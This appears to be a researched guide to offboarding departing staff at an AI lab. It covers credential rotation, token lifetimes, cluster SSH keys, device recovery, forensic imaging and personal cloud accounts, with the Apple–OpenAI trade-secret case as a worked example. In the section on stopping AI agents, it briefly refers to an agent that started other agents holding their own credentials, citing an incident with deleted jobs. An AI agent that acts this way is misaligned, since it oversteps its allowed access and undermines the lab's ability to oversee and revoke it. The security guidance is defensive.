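Ines also knows secrets that the lab can't just switch off because programs still use them, such as the key to the service account that moves half-trained models. Somebody has to rotate these, putting each replacement in place before disabling the old secret. Google Cloud tells administrators to create a new key, deploy it wherever programs used the old one, disable the old key, and delete it only once they know that the new one works. Until the old key is deleted, an administrator can re-enable it if a forgotten program turns out to need it. Weights & Biases' *How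 can I rotate or revoke access?* gives much the same sequence.

Replacing the key doesn't affect tokens that a program has already obtained with it. On Google Cloud, nobody can revoke these service account tokens, which last up to an hour by default and up to 12 hours if the lab has extended them. An administrator who can't wait has to disable the service account, which stops every program that uses it, or apply a policy that denies the account access to the sensitive systems. An hour is probably acceptable for a researcher who leaves on good terms, but it would have been too long for Muneeb Akhter, who deleted about 96 databases in roughly that time.

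It's also hard to know which secrets Ines has seen. Google Cloud advises companies to consider whether a leaver could have found service account keys in places like the source code, which is a real possibility at a lab where researchers can read much of the code. Help Net Security's *AI frenzy feeds credential chaos, secrets leak through code, tools, and infrastructure* reports that internal repositories are much more likely than public ones to contain hardcoded secrets. So the list of secrets to rotate should include those in code that Ines could open, even if nobody gave them to her.

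Google Cloud treats API keys as a smaller risk. Its page on departures says they affect only who pays for requests and give no access to a project's data, although it still recommends replacing any unrestricted ones. Daily Security Review's *Deleted Google API Keys Stay Active for Up to 23 Minutes* describes a greater risk, because services that such keys can reach, including Google's Gemini models, may hold sensitive data. A lab that sends its own research through Gemini should treat these keys as a possible way to reach that research.

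The training cluster needs separate attention because its machines can accept a login without checking with the identity provider. Researchers usually log in with SSH, a standard way of controlling a remote computer by typed commands. Ines keeps a private SSH key on her laptop, and any machine that stores the matching public key will let her in. Google Cloud's OS Login feature ties these keys to a person's Google identity, so they stop working when the company removes the account. Without it, somebody has to remove her keys from the project and from each machine she used. Google Cloud also recommends looking for programs she might have installed as a back door, changed firewall settings, and altered copies of the system image from which new machines start. It advises rebuilding any machine that is in doubt. A lab with thousands of machines can't do all this by hand on the day someone leaves,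 so it needs something like OS Login in place before anyone resigns.

Recovering a departing employee's laptop doesn't guarantee that their access has ended. Google Cloud warns that the tokens its command-line tool stores on a workstation can be copied to another computer, and that the copies can keep working after the original machine is out of reach. An administrator should revoke the tokens centrally.

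### Moving training runs and stopping AI agents

Before 10:00, a colleague should restart Ines's two training runs under a service account that has a named owner, so that revoking her credentials doesn't stop the runs. Files are easier to hand over. Shorebird, for example, transfers a departing employee's Google Drive contents and forwards their email to their manager.

The agent that restarts one of the runs is harder to cut off, because an agent can get its permissions in several ways. If it uses Ines's signed-in session, it will stop when that session ends. If she authorized it through a GitHub App, it has a refresh token that lasts six months. Administrators can't cancel her authorization directly, but they can suspend the app, which may cut off colleagues who use it, or remove her from the enterprise. If she gave the agent an API key or a service account, closing her own accounts has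 no effect on it. The agent may also have started other agents, as in the Anthropic incident with the deleted jobs, and these may have their own credentials.

Most 2026 guidance on this problem comes from companies that sell solutions to it. Valence Security advises companies to find every AI tool their staff use, including unapproved ones, shut down "orphaned tokens and integrations", and check that each access route is closed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI* (2026), which presents a survey commissioned by the security vendor Oasis, reports that AI workflows can create credentials very quickly and that organizations don't rotate them adequately.

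Valence's advice works for an agent that nobody wants any more, but it doesn't cover how to keep one running. Ines's lab could first pause the agent and have her list everything it can access, including any agents it has started. A colleague would then take responsibility for the agent and restart it with new credentials and narrower permissions, and IT would revoke the old credentials. The lab should do this before Ines leaves, since she may be the only person who knows what instructions she gave the agent.

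### One Friday on the clock

This example shows what happens if IT disables Ines's Entra account at 10:00 on Friday and does nothing else. The token lifetimes come from the suppliers' documentation. Her sign-in times are invented, as are the lengths of her results dashboard session (seven days) and her AWS portal session (eight hours, opened at 9:00). The example also assumes that the lab lets AWS role credentials last the full 12 hours, that employees use personal GitHub accounts, and that no application receives automatic updates about disabled accounts.

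| What Ines holds | 10:05 | 11:00 | Saturday, 10:00 | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook email, with continuous access evaluation | May work | Ended | Ended | Ended |
| Application with a one-hour token from 9:50 | Works | Ended | Ended | Ended |
| Results dashboard in her browser | Works | Works | Works | Ended |
| AWS roles through the portal | Works | Works | Ended | Ended |
| Coding agent authorized through a GitHub App | Works | Works | Works | Works |
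| Classic GitHub token | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| SSH key stored on a cluster machine | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Deploy key | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Service account key | Works | Works | Works | Works |

AWS access can last longer than either the portal session or the role credentials alone, because a user can take on a role just before the portal session ends. Ines's portal session ends at 17:00, but if she takes on a role at 16:59, its credentials last until 4:59 on Saturday morning, almost 19 hours after IT disabled her account.

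Five of the nine items still work after 90 days, when her manager has probably stopped thinking about her departure. Removing her from the GitHub enterprise would have ended two of them, the agent's access and the classic token. The SSH key, deploy key and service account key each need a separate action. The lab could finish all of this before lunch on Friday if her colleagues had already moved their scripts to new keys.

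### Checking that old credentials fail

A list of completed tasks doesn't show that the steps worked. With the Weights & Biases fault, for example, IT could disable Ines in Entra correctly and still leave her account open. The lab should try the old keys and tokens it knows about and confirm that the systems reject them. To check permissions, it can use Google Cloud's search for every access policy that names a particular person. The search won't find a service account key that the person copied, because that key acts under the service account's name.

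Daily Security Review reported that older Google API keys kept working for up to 23 minutes after deletion, newer Gemini keys for about a minute, and service account keys for about five seconds. Someone who deletes an older key may therefore wrongly assume that it stopped working at once, or test it right away and wrongly conclude that the deletion failed. A second test half an hour later would show whether the key still works.

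Shorebird checks access in the week after an employee's last day by comparing access logs with a list of the company's accounts and services. That's reasonable for a small company, but at a lab, a week is a long time to leave a working credential with someone who shouldn't have it. The lab could test credentials on the last day and use the later check to look for accounts nobody had listed.

### How long forgotten credentials stay live

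Many credentials keep working for years after they leak. In 2022, GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, confirmed that a set of credentials exposed in public code were valid. When it retested them, nearly 70 percent still worked in January 2025 and over 64 percent in January 2026, according to its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026).

GitGuardian found that newer secrets were even more likely to still work, with 66 percent of those from 2023 still valid, 70 percent of those from 2024 and 77 percent of those from 2025. If the groups are comparable, teams do most of their replacing early, and a key they overlook in the first year will probably keep working for several more. GitGuardian attributes this to teams' fear that rotating secrets will cause outages.

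These figures cover secrets exposed in public code, not keys held by former employees. Public code includes hobby projects whose owners have little reason to care, and a well-run lab should do better. But the exposed secrets were visible to anyone on the internet, whereas no scanner will warn a lab about a key that a former employee remembers or has in an old script.

xAI had such a warning in 2025 and still left a key working for two months. A member of its technical staff had published an API key in code on GitHub, and GitGuardian alerted the employee on March 2, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). On April 30, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team directly, the key still worked. It allowed whoever held it to query at least 60 private or specially trained models, including unreleased versions of xAI's Grok and some apparently trained on SpaceX and Tesla data. It gave use of the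 models, not copies of their weights. xAI told GitGuardian to file a report through its bug bounty program, and a few hours later the code containing the key disappeared from GitHub.

Removing a key from public code doesn't disable it, so anyone who has already copied it can still use it. On July 13, 2025, Marko Elez, an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, published another xAI key, which gave access to more than four dozen models, KrebsOnSecurity reported. The key was removed from GitHub soon after GitGuardian emailed him, but it still worked the next day, according to CPO Magazine's *Controversial DOGE Employee Inadvertently Published API Key*.

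Both cases show the weakness of leaving a key in one person's care, though neither is known to have involved someone who had left. The first warning in March went to the employee, not the company. If the employee had left xAI by then, the company would have depended on a former employee to pass the warning on.

A former employee's account can be dangerous even when they do nothing wrong. CISA's *Threat Actor Leverages Compromised Account of Former Employee* (2024) describes an intrusion at a US state government organization, which CISA investigated after documents about the organization's computers and users appeared on a dark web site. An unidentified intruder had signed in to the internal network with a former employee's administrator account. The organization had failed to remove the account, according to SecurityWeek's *Ex-Employee’s Admin Credentials Used in US Gov Agency Hack*.

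The former employee's password was publicly available from a separate data breach, so the intruder didn't need the employee's help. OODA Loop reports that the intruder then found a second set of credentials on a SharePoint server, which gave administrator rights over both the organization's own directory and its cloud directory. Closing the former employee's account would have blocked the route the intruder used to get in. CISA listed continuous removal of unneeded accounts, especially privileged ones, first among its recommendations, followed by multifactor authentication and secure storage for credentials.

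## Recovering laptops, phones and security keys

Departing staff may still have a lab laptop after IT has closed their accounts. Most people return theirs without fuss, but the lab needs a procedure for the few who refuse and for those who return one laptop but forget another they borrowed months earlier.

### What an unreturned laptop still offers

If a departing employee worked on the lab's code, their laptop probably holds a copy of the whole repository, including earlier versions. It may also hold results, slides and months of downloaded messages. Encryption protects these files from a thief, but not from the employee, who knows the password. An offline laptop normally checks that password against a record on its own disk, so the employee may still be able to log in weeks after IT disabled their account.

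A lab can install a certificate on each work laptop, a small file that proves the machine belongs to the company, so that its systems can reject unknown machines. Anthropic allows only company-managed devices to sign in to systems with model weights. That rule would stop a leaver's home computer, but an unreturned work laptop would pass the check until IT revoked its certificate or blocked the device. Whoever holds the laptop would still need a working account, but a colleague's password would be enough.

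A departing employee's laptop may also hold sessions and tokens, some of which can keep working for hours or months after the account is closed. File-syncing programs are a particular worry because they run in the background. If the storage service doesn't register that the employee has left, the laptop may go on downloading colleagues' new work.

### Getting everything back

The steps are the same for office and remote staff, but the timing differs.

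| Step | Ines works in the office | Ines works from home, far from any office |
|---|---|---|
| Match the asset register to the person | Go through the list with her a week ahead | Do the same by video, and have her read out the serial numbers |
| Lock the laptop remotely | When she hands it over, or at the end of the day if she doesn't | At the end of her last call |
| Collect it | IT signs for each item at the desk | She uses a prepaid, insured box that arrived before her last day |
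| Deregister the security key | When IT closes her accounts | At the same time, without waiting for the box |
| Make a forensic image, if her case calls for one | Before anyone reuses the laptop | When the box arrives, after checking the seal |

The asset register is the weakest part of the recovery process. It records what the lab issued, but people swap machines, borrow them for conferences and keep old ones after an upgrade. Staff can make a better list by combining the register with the sign-in logs, which show every computer that used the departing employee's account in the past 90 days. If the logs show a laptop that isn't on the register, somebody should ask the employee about it before they leave.

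A remote lock makes the laptop unusable until someone enters a code that IT holds. The laptop must connect to the internet to receive the lock command. IT must also send the command before removing the laptop from the management system, because the lab can't send commands to the laptop after that. An administrator working from memory could easily do these two steps in the wrong order.

Most management systems can also erase a laptop remotely, but when one is late, it is nearly always better to lock it first. Erasing destroys evidence along with the files and can't be undone. It makes sense once the lab has given up on getting the machine back, or if it thinks someone is about to get past the lock.

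For each item, the lab should record the serial number, the condition, who handed it over, who received it, when, and where it went next. Lawyers call this record a chain of custody. If a laptop sat in an unlocked cupboard for three weeks, Ines could later argue that someone else put the files there, and the lab would have trouble proving otherwise. If a remote employee ships a device back, the courier's tracking number and a photo of the sealed box document its trip to the IT desk.

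The lab should also ask departing staff not to wipe their laptops themselves. People do this out of politeness or to remove family photos, but it destroys the same evidence as a wipe by IT would. Having IT copy the photos for them is kinder and safer.

If a departing employee doesn't return the laptop, the lab has limited leverage. In California, for example, an employer must pay final wages on time whether or not the employee has returned the equipment. A reminder and a call from the manager will probably settle most cases, and a lawyer's letter can settle some of the rest. OpenAI's *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), a public reply to Apple's lawsuit, reproduces emails from an outside lawyer for Apple who had written to a former employee on February 23 about company information he had kept. According to the lawyer, the former employee promptly called and offered to cooperate.

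### Security keys and phones

A security key contains a secret that is hard to copy off it, and each service a departing employee uses it with keeps a matching record. Deregistering the key from an account deletes that record, so the key no longer opens the account even if the employee still has it. If IT collects the key without deregistering it, the record stays on the account.

Deregistering a security key matters more than recovering it. Companies commonly tell staff to register two keys so that losing one doesn't lock them out, and Ines's second key may be at home. IT should therefore delete every sign-in method on her account, including any phone app that approves sign-ins, and not just the key whose serial number is on the form. Services outside the identity provider keep their own lists of keys, so IT should delete her sign-in methods there too.

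Ines may also have used the key to protect her personal email. If she hands it in without removing it from that account first, she could lock herself out, so the lab should warn her a few days before she returns it. The lab should also reset the key before giving it to anyone else.

When Ines hands over her work phone, IT should get the passcode, since a technician may not be able to read or copy what is stored on the phone without it. IT should also check which accounts use her work number for recovery. If she keeps the number when she leaves, the recovery codes for those accounts will go to her.

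### Copying the disk before anyone erases it

A forensic image is an exact copy of a device's storage. A technician makes it without changing the original, then calculates a hash, a short string that would be different if anyone altered the copy. Investigators work from duplicates of the image, and anyone can check a duplicate by recalculating its hash. If the disk is encrypted, the image can't be read without the password or a recovery key, so the lab has to save the recovery key before it deletes the laptop's record from the management system.

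Besides the files Ines could see, an image of the laptop's disk can show which USB drives she connected, when she opened and copied particular files, which websites she uploaded to, and sometimes traces of what she deleted. Some of this is also in the lab's server logs, but they don't record files copied from the laptop to a USB drive at home.

Quickly wiping a laptop for reuse destroys everything stored on it. Many recent laptops encrypt their contents by default, and erasing one discards the encryption key, which makes the contents unreadable within seconds, even to a recovery specialist. The temptation to wipe laptops quickly is strongest at a fast-growing lab, where new hires are about to start and IT is short of machines.

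Holding a returned laptop before reusing it costs little. A $3,000 laptop that the lab expects to use for three years loses about $250 of its value over 90 days on a shelf, and storing a one-terabyte image of its drive costs at most a few tens of dollars a month. A lab that spends billions on computing can afford both, and the main expense is the technician's time.

The standards on departing staff don't specify how long to keep disk images, so a lab has to choose a period. It could reasonably image the laptop of anyone who had access to model weights or training code, anyone it dismissed, anyone who ignored its exit requests, and anyone whose logs show unusual transfers. For everyone else, it could leave the laptop untouched for 90 days and then wipe it.

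A year is a sensible default for keeping the images, because suspicion tends to come late. It took months in the cases of Di Liu and the man who went back to Apple. There's a case for keeping them longer, since US federal law gives the owner of a trade secret three years to sue from when it discovered the theft or should have. But an image also contains whatever private material the person had on the laptop, and European data protection law doesn't allow a company to keep personal data longer than it needs to, so there's also a case for deleting the images sooner. If the lab comes to expect a lawsuit, US courts require it to keep relevant evidence, so it has to stop routine deletion.

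### Chang Liu's other computer

Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI began with the departure of an engineer, Chang Liu, who did not return Apple's laptop or answer its messages. (Di Liu, who worked on the Vision Pro, is a different person.) The files involved were hardware designs and other engineering documents, not model weights. The account below comes from Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) and consists of allegations, many of which OpenAI disputes.

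Apple says it normally requires departing staff to return laptops, phones, badges and other equipment, and reminds them that their duty of confidentiality continues. It says it also disables their access to its network storage, an externally run cloud service that holds engineering files and project documents.

Liu had spent more than eight years at Apple and worked on the iPhone. He left on January 22, 2026, to join OpenAI. Around that time Apple asked him to confirm that he had returned his devices, schedule an exit interview and sign a confidentiality reminder, but he didn't respond. He kept at least one Apple computer. Within hours of leaving, he told Yu-Ting Peng, a colleague who still worked at Apple, "I still have another computer". Apple says he planned to use it to look up confidential information and discuss it with her that evening.

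In the following weeks he also used Peng's work computer, which was already signed in to Apple's network. Anything he opened that way would presumably have looked like Peng's normal work.

Around February 9, 18 days after his last day, Liu found that he could still get into the network storage. Apple blames an authentication bug that it didn't know about at the time. Liu told Peng about it with an "LOL" and called it "so funny". Over several weeks, while he was developing hardware for OpenAI, he allegedly downloaded dozens of confidential files, including a set of technical documents more than a thousand pages long and a presentation on how Apple makes and tests the circuit boards in its devices. He also sent links to project folders to Peng, who left for OpenAI on April 16.

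Apple says it found the downloads through its own investigation and immediately cut off the former employee's access. When it sued on July 10, it still didn't have the laptop. *Apple Claims Former Employee Stole Trade Secrets for OpenAI* (Wright, 2026) reports that OpenAI handed it over about six weeks later. By then it had been missing for seven months.

Apple's lawyers said on August 31 that the laptop showed Liu had downloaded a confidential circuit schematic and used it in his work at OpenAI, according to *Apple Accuses OpenAI of Destroying Evidence in Exchange of Barbs* (Welch, 2026). Wright adds that Liu allegedly loaded the schematic into LTspice, a program that simulates circuits, and had an AI agent run the simulations. A forensic expert for OpenAI reported no evidence that Liu used the file with any AI platform.

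Apple also said the laptop held instructions from Liu to a colleague for destroying evidence, and the colleague's agreement to follow them. A court order of October 13, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026), gives the details. According to Apple, Liu told Peng in June to have Apple-issued devices "restored" and then to start using them more. Qureshi's *Apple Claims OpenAI Took 481 Trade Secrets in Amended Lawsuit* (2026) describes them as personal devices.

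Restoring an Apple device often means erasing it and reinstalling its software, so Apple reads this as an order to destroy evidence. It could also be innocent, because people restore devices to put them back into use, and Apple hadn't yet sued. But if the devices did belong to Apple, Peng should have returned them in April, and then no one but Apple could have restored them. The defendants point out that Apple doesn't argue that either of them deleted or restored anything.

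Judge Edward Davila declined to decide between the experts on deletion at this stage. But he accepted that logs and similar traces were at risk of being lost, and ordered the defendants to hand over the forensic images they had already made. OpenAI also agreed to collect images of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*.

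Apple asked for a forensic inspection of all devices and repositories containing its trade secrets, which the judge called a "huge ask", according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). Apple's lawyer then said the company would limit the inspections to a small number of employees. An employer can image its own laptop without asking anyone on the day it comes back, but once the laptop has gone to a competitor, the employer needs the competitor's cooperation or a judge's order.

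### Why the storage was still open

Apple attributes the open access to a rare, previously unknown bug that it says it fixed quickly. It concedes that the bug affected a few other people, but says its server logs show no sign that they opened or took confidential files.

OpenAI says that what Apple calls "residual access" is common at Apple because the company is "failing to properly manage system access when people leave." It says some former employees still have access to Apple files without wanting it or even knowing they have it. In a filing reported by Welch, it also criticized Apple's "sloppy procedures" for handling departures. OpenAI says Liu opened the documents to help Apple employees with their work for Apple.

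OpenAI published some of his messages to support this, and they show former colleagues asking him for help several times after he left. On March 5, for example, someone asked him about a component's power supply, and he told them which team folder to look in. Another person on the thread called the exchange "highly irregular" and asked to be removed.

The messages explain much less well what he allegedly did on February 9. None of them was sent in the first 12 days of February, and none shows a colleague asking him to download anything from Apple's storage. OpenAI may have other messages that it hasn't published.

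They do lend some support to its criticism of Apple's procedures. On the morning of January 23, the day after Liu's last day, a colleague was still copying his work files with AirDrop, Apple's tool for sending files between nearby devices. The colleague planned to "complete the airdrop and then click the sad button in workday." Workday is a widely used HR system, and the button presumably recorded Liu's departure. A little over two hours later, the colleague got a message that made them nervous and decided to press the button before the copying had finished. If pressing it prompted IT to close Liu's accounts, the slow file transfer kept them open for most of a day.

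The same messages suggest that Liu had left a laptop with this colleague and that it was still connected to his personal iCloud account. This would fit his remark to Peng about "another" computer. A manager who saw one laptop on the desk could easily have assumed he had returned everything, and would have needed a complete list of his devices to see that one was missing.

It's hard to say who is right about how common the problem is, because Apple doesn't say how many people it means by a "few" and OpenAI's statement gives no example other than Liu. Even by Apple's account, the access stayed open for at least 18 days before Liu noticed it, and Apple took longer to notice. Apple's server logs were good enough to check afterwards what the other affected people had done. If Apple had compared those logs every day with a list of people who had left, Liu's name should have come up on about February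 10.

Apple denies OpenAI's November counterclaims and says OpenAI is already under an order to stop using Apple's confidential information, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). Qureshi reports that Apple has since accused OpenAI of taking 481 trade secrets, up from 104. The trial won't start before July 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026).

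### Which step would have stopped him

If Apple's account is right, remotely locking every computer in Liu's name on the evening of January 22 was the step most likely to have stopped him. It didn't require a response from Liu, who wasn't replying, and it would have worked despite the bug in the storage service. The laptop had to be online to receive the lock, but Liu also had to be online to download anything. Apple could also have known about the laptop, since it says he had signed it in to the company's network before he left.

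This assumes that Apple managed the laptop remotely and that he needed that particular machine. The complaint mentions a "program that allowed the access". If that program would have worked on his own computer, locking the laptop would only have slowed him down. Apple would then have needed the daily check of its logs, which would not have caught him until after his first visit.

Closing his account wouldn't have been enough, because he got in even though Apple says it disables storage access for everyone who leaves. An exit interview or a signed reminder probably wouldn't have helped either, because he had already signed an agreement imposing the same duties and, according to Apple, knew he was breaking it. An image of the laptop he left behind could only have shown what he did before he left.

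No step in Liu's offboarding could have stopped Peng from sharing information either. Apple alleges that Peng sent Liu frequent updates on confidential projects for months, and she was an employee who was entitled to be signed in until April 16.

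## Handling personal devices and personal cloud accounts

A lab can lock, collect and copy a work laptop because it owns the machine. It doesn't own a departing employee's phone, home computer or cloud storage, and it probably has no list of them. Some company material will be on them even if the employee has been careful, because ordinary work puts it there.

### How work files reach personal property

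Macs can sync the Desktop and Documents folders to iCloud, Apple's cloud storage. Suppose Ines once signed in to her work laptop with her personal account to read her messages, and left syncing on. Every file she saved to her desktop then also went to her personal iCloud storage, and she may never have noticed. The company can't delete those files from her account itself. For accidents like this, *Resolve accidental uploads to iCloud*, a support page from the security company Mimecast, has the employee sign in and delete the company's files, with the security team helping to identify them.

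MacRumors' *Apple's iCloud File Sharing Left Ex-Employees With Access to Secret Documents* (2026) summarizes The Information's interviews with more than half a dozen former Apple employees. They said company documents, including plans for product launches, kept syncing to their personal devices after they left. Some said they were notified when a colleague updated a file. Apple gives staff two terabytes of iCloud storage and encourages them to link it to their personal account. An iPhone allows only one main account at a time, so most employees link the two to avoid carrying a second phone.

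Apple automatically removes some of this material. According to Gruber (2026), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, a folder called "Apple Work" disappears from a person's iCloud when they leave, but files that colleagues shared from outside that folder stay. Colleagues shared those files with the person's account, which can have several email addresses, so closing the work address doesn't remove the person's access. Gruber calls this a humane way to treat someone's digital identity, but it also means that Apple may have to ask many colleagues to stop sharing their files with one leaver.

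The table covers the main places where Ines might have the lab's material.

| Place | What the lab can remove alone | What needs her help | What the lab can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal cloud storage | Folders it manages and files it shared | Anything she saved elsewhere in the account | Other copies, and whom she shared them with |
| Work chat on her phone | The work account, and a separate work area if she has one | Screenshots and exported chats | Her personal messages and photos |
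| Personal GitHub account | Her access to the lab's code | Code she put in her own repositories | Her private repositories |
| Home backups | Nothing | Everything | Whether a backup exists |
| Personal AI assistant | Nothing | Chats and uploaded files | The whole account |
| Company-paid AI assistant | Accounts in a workspace it administers | Chats in a subscription she owns and the lab reimburses | Chats she copied elsewhere |

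Researchers often bring a personal GitHub account to a new job because it shows years of their public work. When the lab removes a departing researcher's access to a private repository, GitHub also deletes any fork of it in her personal account, but copies she downloaded to a home computer stay there. If she pasted a lab script into her own public repository, the lab can at least find it and send GitHub a copyright notice.

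Home backups are easy to forget. A computer may back up its files to an external drive every night, so files that Ines deletes from her desktop in good faith remain on the drive.

AI assistants are a newer way for company data to reach personal accounts. Ines might paste a failing script into a personal chatbot account, or let a note-taking app record a meeting, which can capture information that isn't in any document. Law360's *Advisory Co. Says Ex-Worker Stole Client Data Via AI Notes* reports that a benefits and risk advisory firm has sued a former employee, alleging that she used an unapproved note-taking app to record confidential client meetings before she joined a competitor.

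If Ines used a rival lab's assistant, that lab now has the confidential text on its servers. If she used her own lab's consumer product, her lab holds the chats, but she wrote them as a customer. If the lab read them to check up on her, it would have a hard time reassuring its other customers about their own privacy.

### Keeping work separate on one device

The best time to deal with personal devices is when someone joins. Android phones and iPhones can both hold a separate work area where the lab manages the apps and accounts. The lab can see which apps are in the work area and some basic facts about the phone, such as its model, but it can't read personal messages or browse personal photos.

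When Ines leaves, IT can use selective erasure, which deletes the work area and leaves the rest of the phone alone. As with a laptop, the phone has to be online to receive the command. Before sending the command, IT should check that the chat records it needs are also on the lab's servers, because the erasure destroys anything stored only in the work area.

A work area doesn't help with material that never passed through it. If Ines's team moved its group chat to a personal messaging app because it was quicker, the lab has no control over the copies on the team's phones. The lab can block copying and pasting out of its own apps, but it can't stop someone from photographing a screen with another phone.

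The lab can restrict personal cloud accounts on laptops in two ways. Management settings can turn off file syncing to a personal account while still letting the employee use it for messages or passwords. A stricter network filter can allow only company accounts to sign in to services such as Google and Microsoft. The filter prevents more leaks, but it works only for traffic that passes through it, and it interferes with legitimate work. For example, an employee might be unable to open a draft she is writing with university co-authors until one of them shares it with her work account.

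Switching off file syncing is a sensible minimum for everyone. A lab could reserve the filter for people who work with model weights or training code, and give them work phones too. An $800 phone that lasts three years costs about $270 a year, and a few people will complain about carrying two phones.

### What the law and staff will accept

The opposite approach is to install the employer's software on devices that staff own. In 2025 xAI told the staff who tutor its chatbot Grok to install the tracking program Hubstaff on their personal computers, according to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Puts His AI Company's Employees Under Surveillance*, which relays a Business Insider report. The requirement applied to staff without a company computer too, and the deadline was July 11, though xAI later told staff they could wait.

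The program was meant to track productivity, and it would also have been a poor tool for offboarding. A tutor who left would still have had company software on a personal machine, and the tutor and xAI would have had to trust each other about its removal. If xAI had issued laptops, it would have avoided this problem and could have locked the devices.

Staff can object to monitoring on company machines too. Meta is installing software on its US employees' work computers that records mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and takes occasional screenshots. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* found workers on edge about it. If an employee opens a personal account on such a machine, the employer may get a screenshot of it.

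In a lawsuit reported by Fortune (2024), Apple manager Amar Bhakta alleges that the company bars personal use of the devices it issues, which pushes many employees to use their own devices for work. He alleges that Apple then claims the right to "access, search, and use" the data on those personal devices. If this is true, a policy meant to separate work from private life led employees to mix the two.

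The law also limits what a lab can do with a personal account it happens to have access to. In *Lazette v. Kulmatycki* (2013), a woman alleged that she had returned her work phone believing she had removed her personal email account, and that her former supervisor then read 48,000 of her messages. A federal court in Ohio let her claim proceed for the messages she hadn't yet opened, and rejected the argument that leaving the account open amounted to permission. If Ines returns a laptop with her personal email open, IT should sign out of the account without reading anything.

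Section 980 of California's Labor Code bars employers from even asking employees for personal passwords, or asking them to open personal accounts while the employer watches. The section covers "social media," which it defines broadly enough to include email and online accounts in general. An employer may ask for material that it reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct. In a routine departure, then, a San Francisco lab should ask the employee to search their own accounts and report what they find, rather than ask them to scroll through their cloud folder on a video call.

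In Europe, a signed consent form gives a lab little protection, since regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. A lab there generally needs a different legal basis for searching or monitoring, and any search or monitoring has to be proportionate.

### Eight days with Chang Liu's iCloud

Apple accuses Chang Liu, an engineer, of downloading hardware files after he joined OpenAI. Messages that OpenAI published show that his personal iCloud account held work his team still needed. During his handover, a colleague used an Apple laptop signed in to that account to copy his work files. The table converts the message times to California time.

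| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, January 22, 3:25 p.m. | They discuss using a 64-gigabyte drive for "200 ish", presumably gigabytes |
| Friday, January 23, 9:41 a.m. | Liu suggests also copying the rest of his Apple iCloud folder, mostly files other people shared with him |
| Friday, 11:33 a.m. | The colleague sees a notice that "Chang" has joined a travel spreadsheet, gets nervous and goes to record the departure |
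| Monday, January 26, 5:45 p.m. | Liu says his iCloud can stay connected, but suggests signing out of his messages because his new company's might appear |
| Friday, January 30, 9:54 a.m. | Liu mentions that the folder has gone from his iCloud |
| Friday, 5:34 p.m. | The colleague signs out of his iCloud and declines to keep a copy |

Both people in the office that week seem to have been trying to help, and the tone is friendly throughout. Liu resigned on his last day, so he had only hours to hand over eight years of work, according to Apple's court motion, quoted in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Responds to Apple's Lawsuit and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). That timing would fit the practice Apple described in its case against Di Liu, of ending access early for someone it knows is going to a competitor. If Apple did that here, the rush was part of the reason his exit was improvised.

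The colleague was doing a job that Apple's IT department should have done. A one-gigabit-per-second office network can move 200 gigabytes in under half an hour, and an administrator could have copied the managed folder to team storage without touching Liu's account. Instead, the work depended on AirDrop and a drive that was too small. The folder was gone by January 30, when Liu told the colleague to ask for a backup if anything was missing. It was probably the "Apple Work" folder that Gruber describes, so Apple's automatic cleanup may have removed files that Liu's team still wanted.

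Liu said he didn't think he had the travel spreadsheet, and he and the colleague decided that the notice referred to another employee called Chang. They may well have been right, but the worried colleague had no way to check whether a former employee had just opened a company document.

This was also a problem for OpenAI. Apple's motion says Liu was due to start there on Tuesday, January 27. If he did, an Apple laptop stayed signed in to his personal iCloud account for his first four working days at OpenAI. Liu saw the danger with his messages, and the colleague promised to finish the next day and "log everything out", but signed out of iCloud three days later than promised. OpenAI could have prevented this by asking new hires, on or before their first day, whether they were still signed in to personal accounts on a former employer's machine.

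None of this settles Apple's case against Liu. Apple accepts that he worked with his old team to return information from his iCloud, but says the downloads it is suing over came from a separate cloud storage service. Daring Fireball counts 37 documents downloaded on five occasions, the last on April 27.

OpenAI's lawyers argue more broadly that Apple encourages staff to use personal iCloud accounts for work, gives leavers too little time to return things, and lets former teammates ask them for help afterwards, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI calls trade secret dispute ‘a mess of Apple’s own making’*. The handover supports the first two points. They could matter legally because trade secret protection generally depends on whether a company took reasonable measures to protect its information, as The Next Web's *OpenAI tells the court Apple’s trade-secret case is “a mess…”* explains. The argument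 is stronger for files that Apple's systems left in someone's iCloud than for files someone went back and downloaded months later.

### When deleting files destroys evidence

A former employee who finds old work files on a home computer will usually want to delete them, and the lab would usually welcome that. Once a lawsuit looks likely, however, both the former employee and the lab must preserve evidence. If someone deletes evidence to keep it from the other side, a judge can tell the jury to assume that it was unfavorable to the person who deleted it. An innocent person is unlikely to face that penalty but may spend a long time proving their innocence. Gizmodo's *AI Startups and the Case of the Allegedly Missing Trade Secrets* reports that xAI alleges Xuechen Li, who had agreed to a search of his devices, deleted files to "cover his tracks". A well-meaning cleanup could look much the same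 in the logs.

Keeping the files is also uncomfortable. MacRumors reports that some former Apple employees were petrified that deleting theirs would attract Apple's attention. In a dispute that has since been settled, the chip company Rivos accused Apple of deliberately leaving files with former staff to create a pretext for suing them. Apple says it doesn't pursue people who accidentally have its documents in a personal iCloud account, but a former employee can't be sure Apple will agree that it was an accident.

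Scale AI, which labels data for training AI models, sued its rival Mercor and a former manager, Eugene Ling, on September 3, 2025. Scale alleges that before Ling left the company, he pitched Mercor's services to a major Scale customer and, after meeting Mercor's chief executive, moved more than 100 documents to his personal Google Drive. The documents contained customer strategies and product information, not model weights. Ling wrote that he "never used" the files and had no bad intent.

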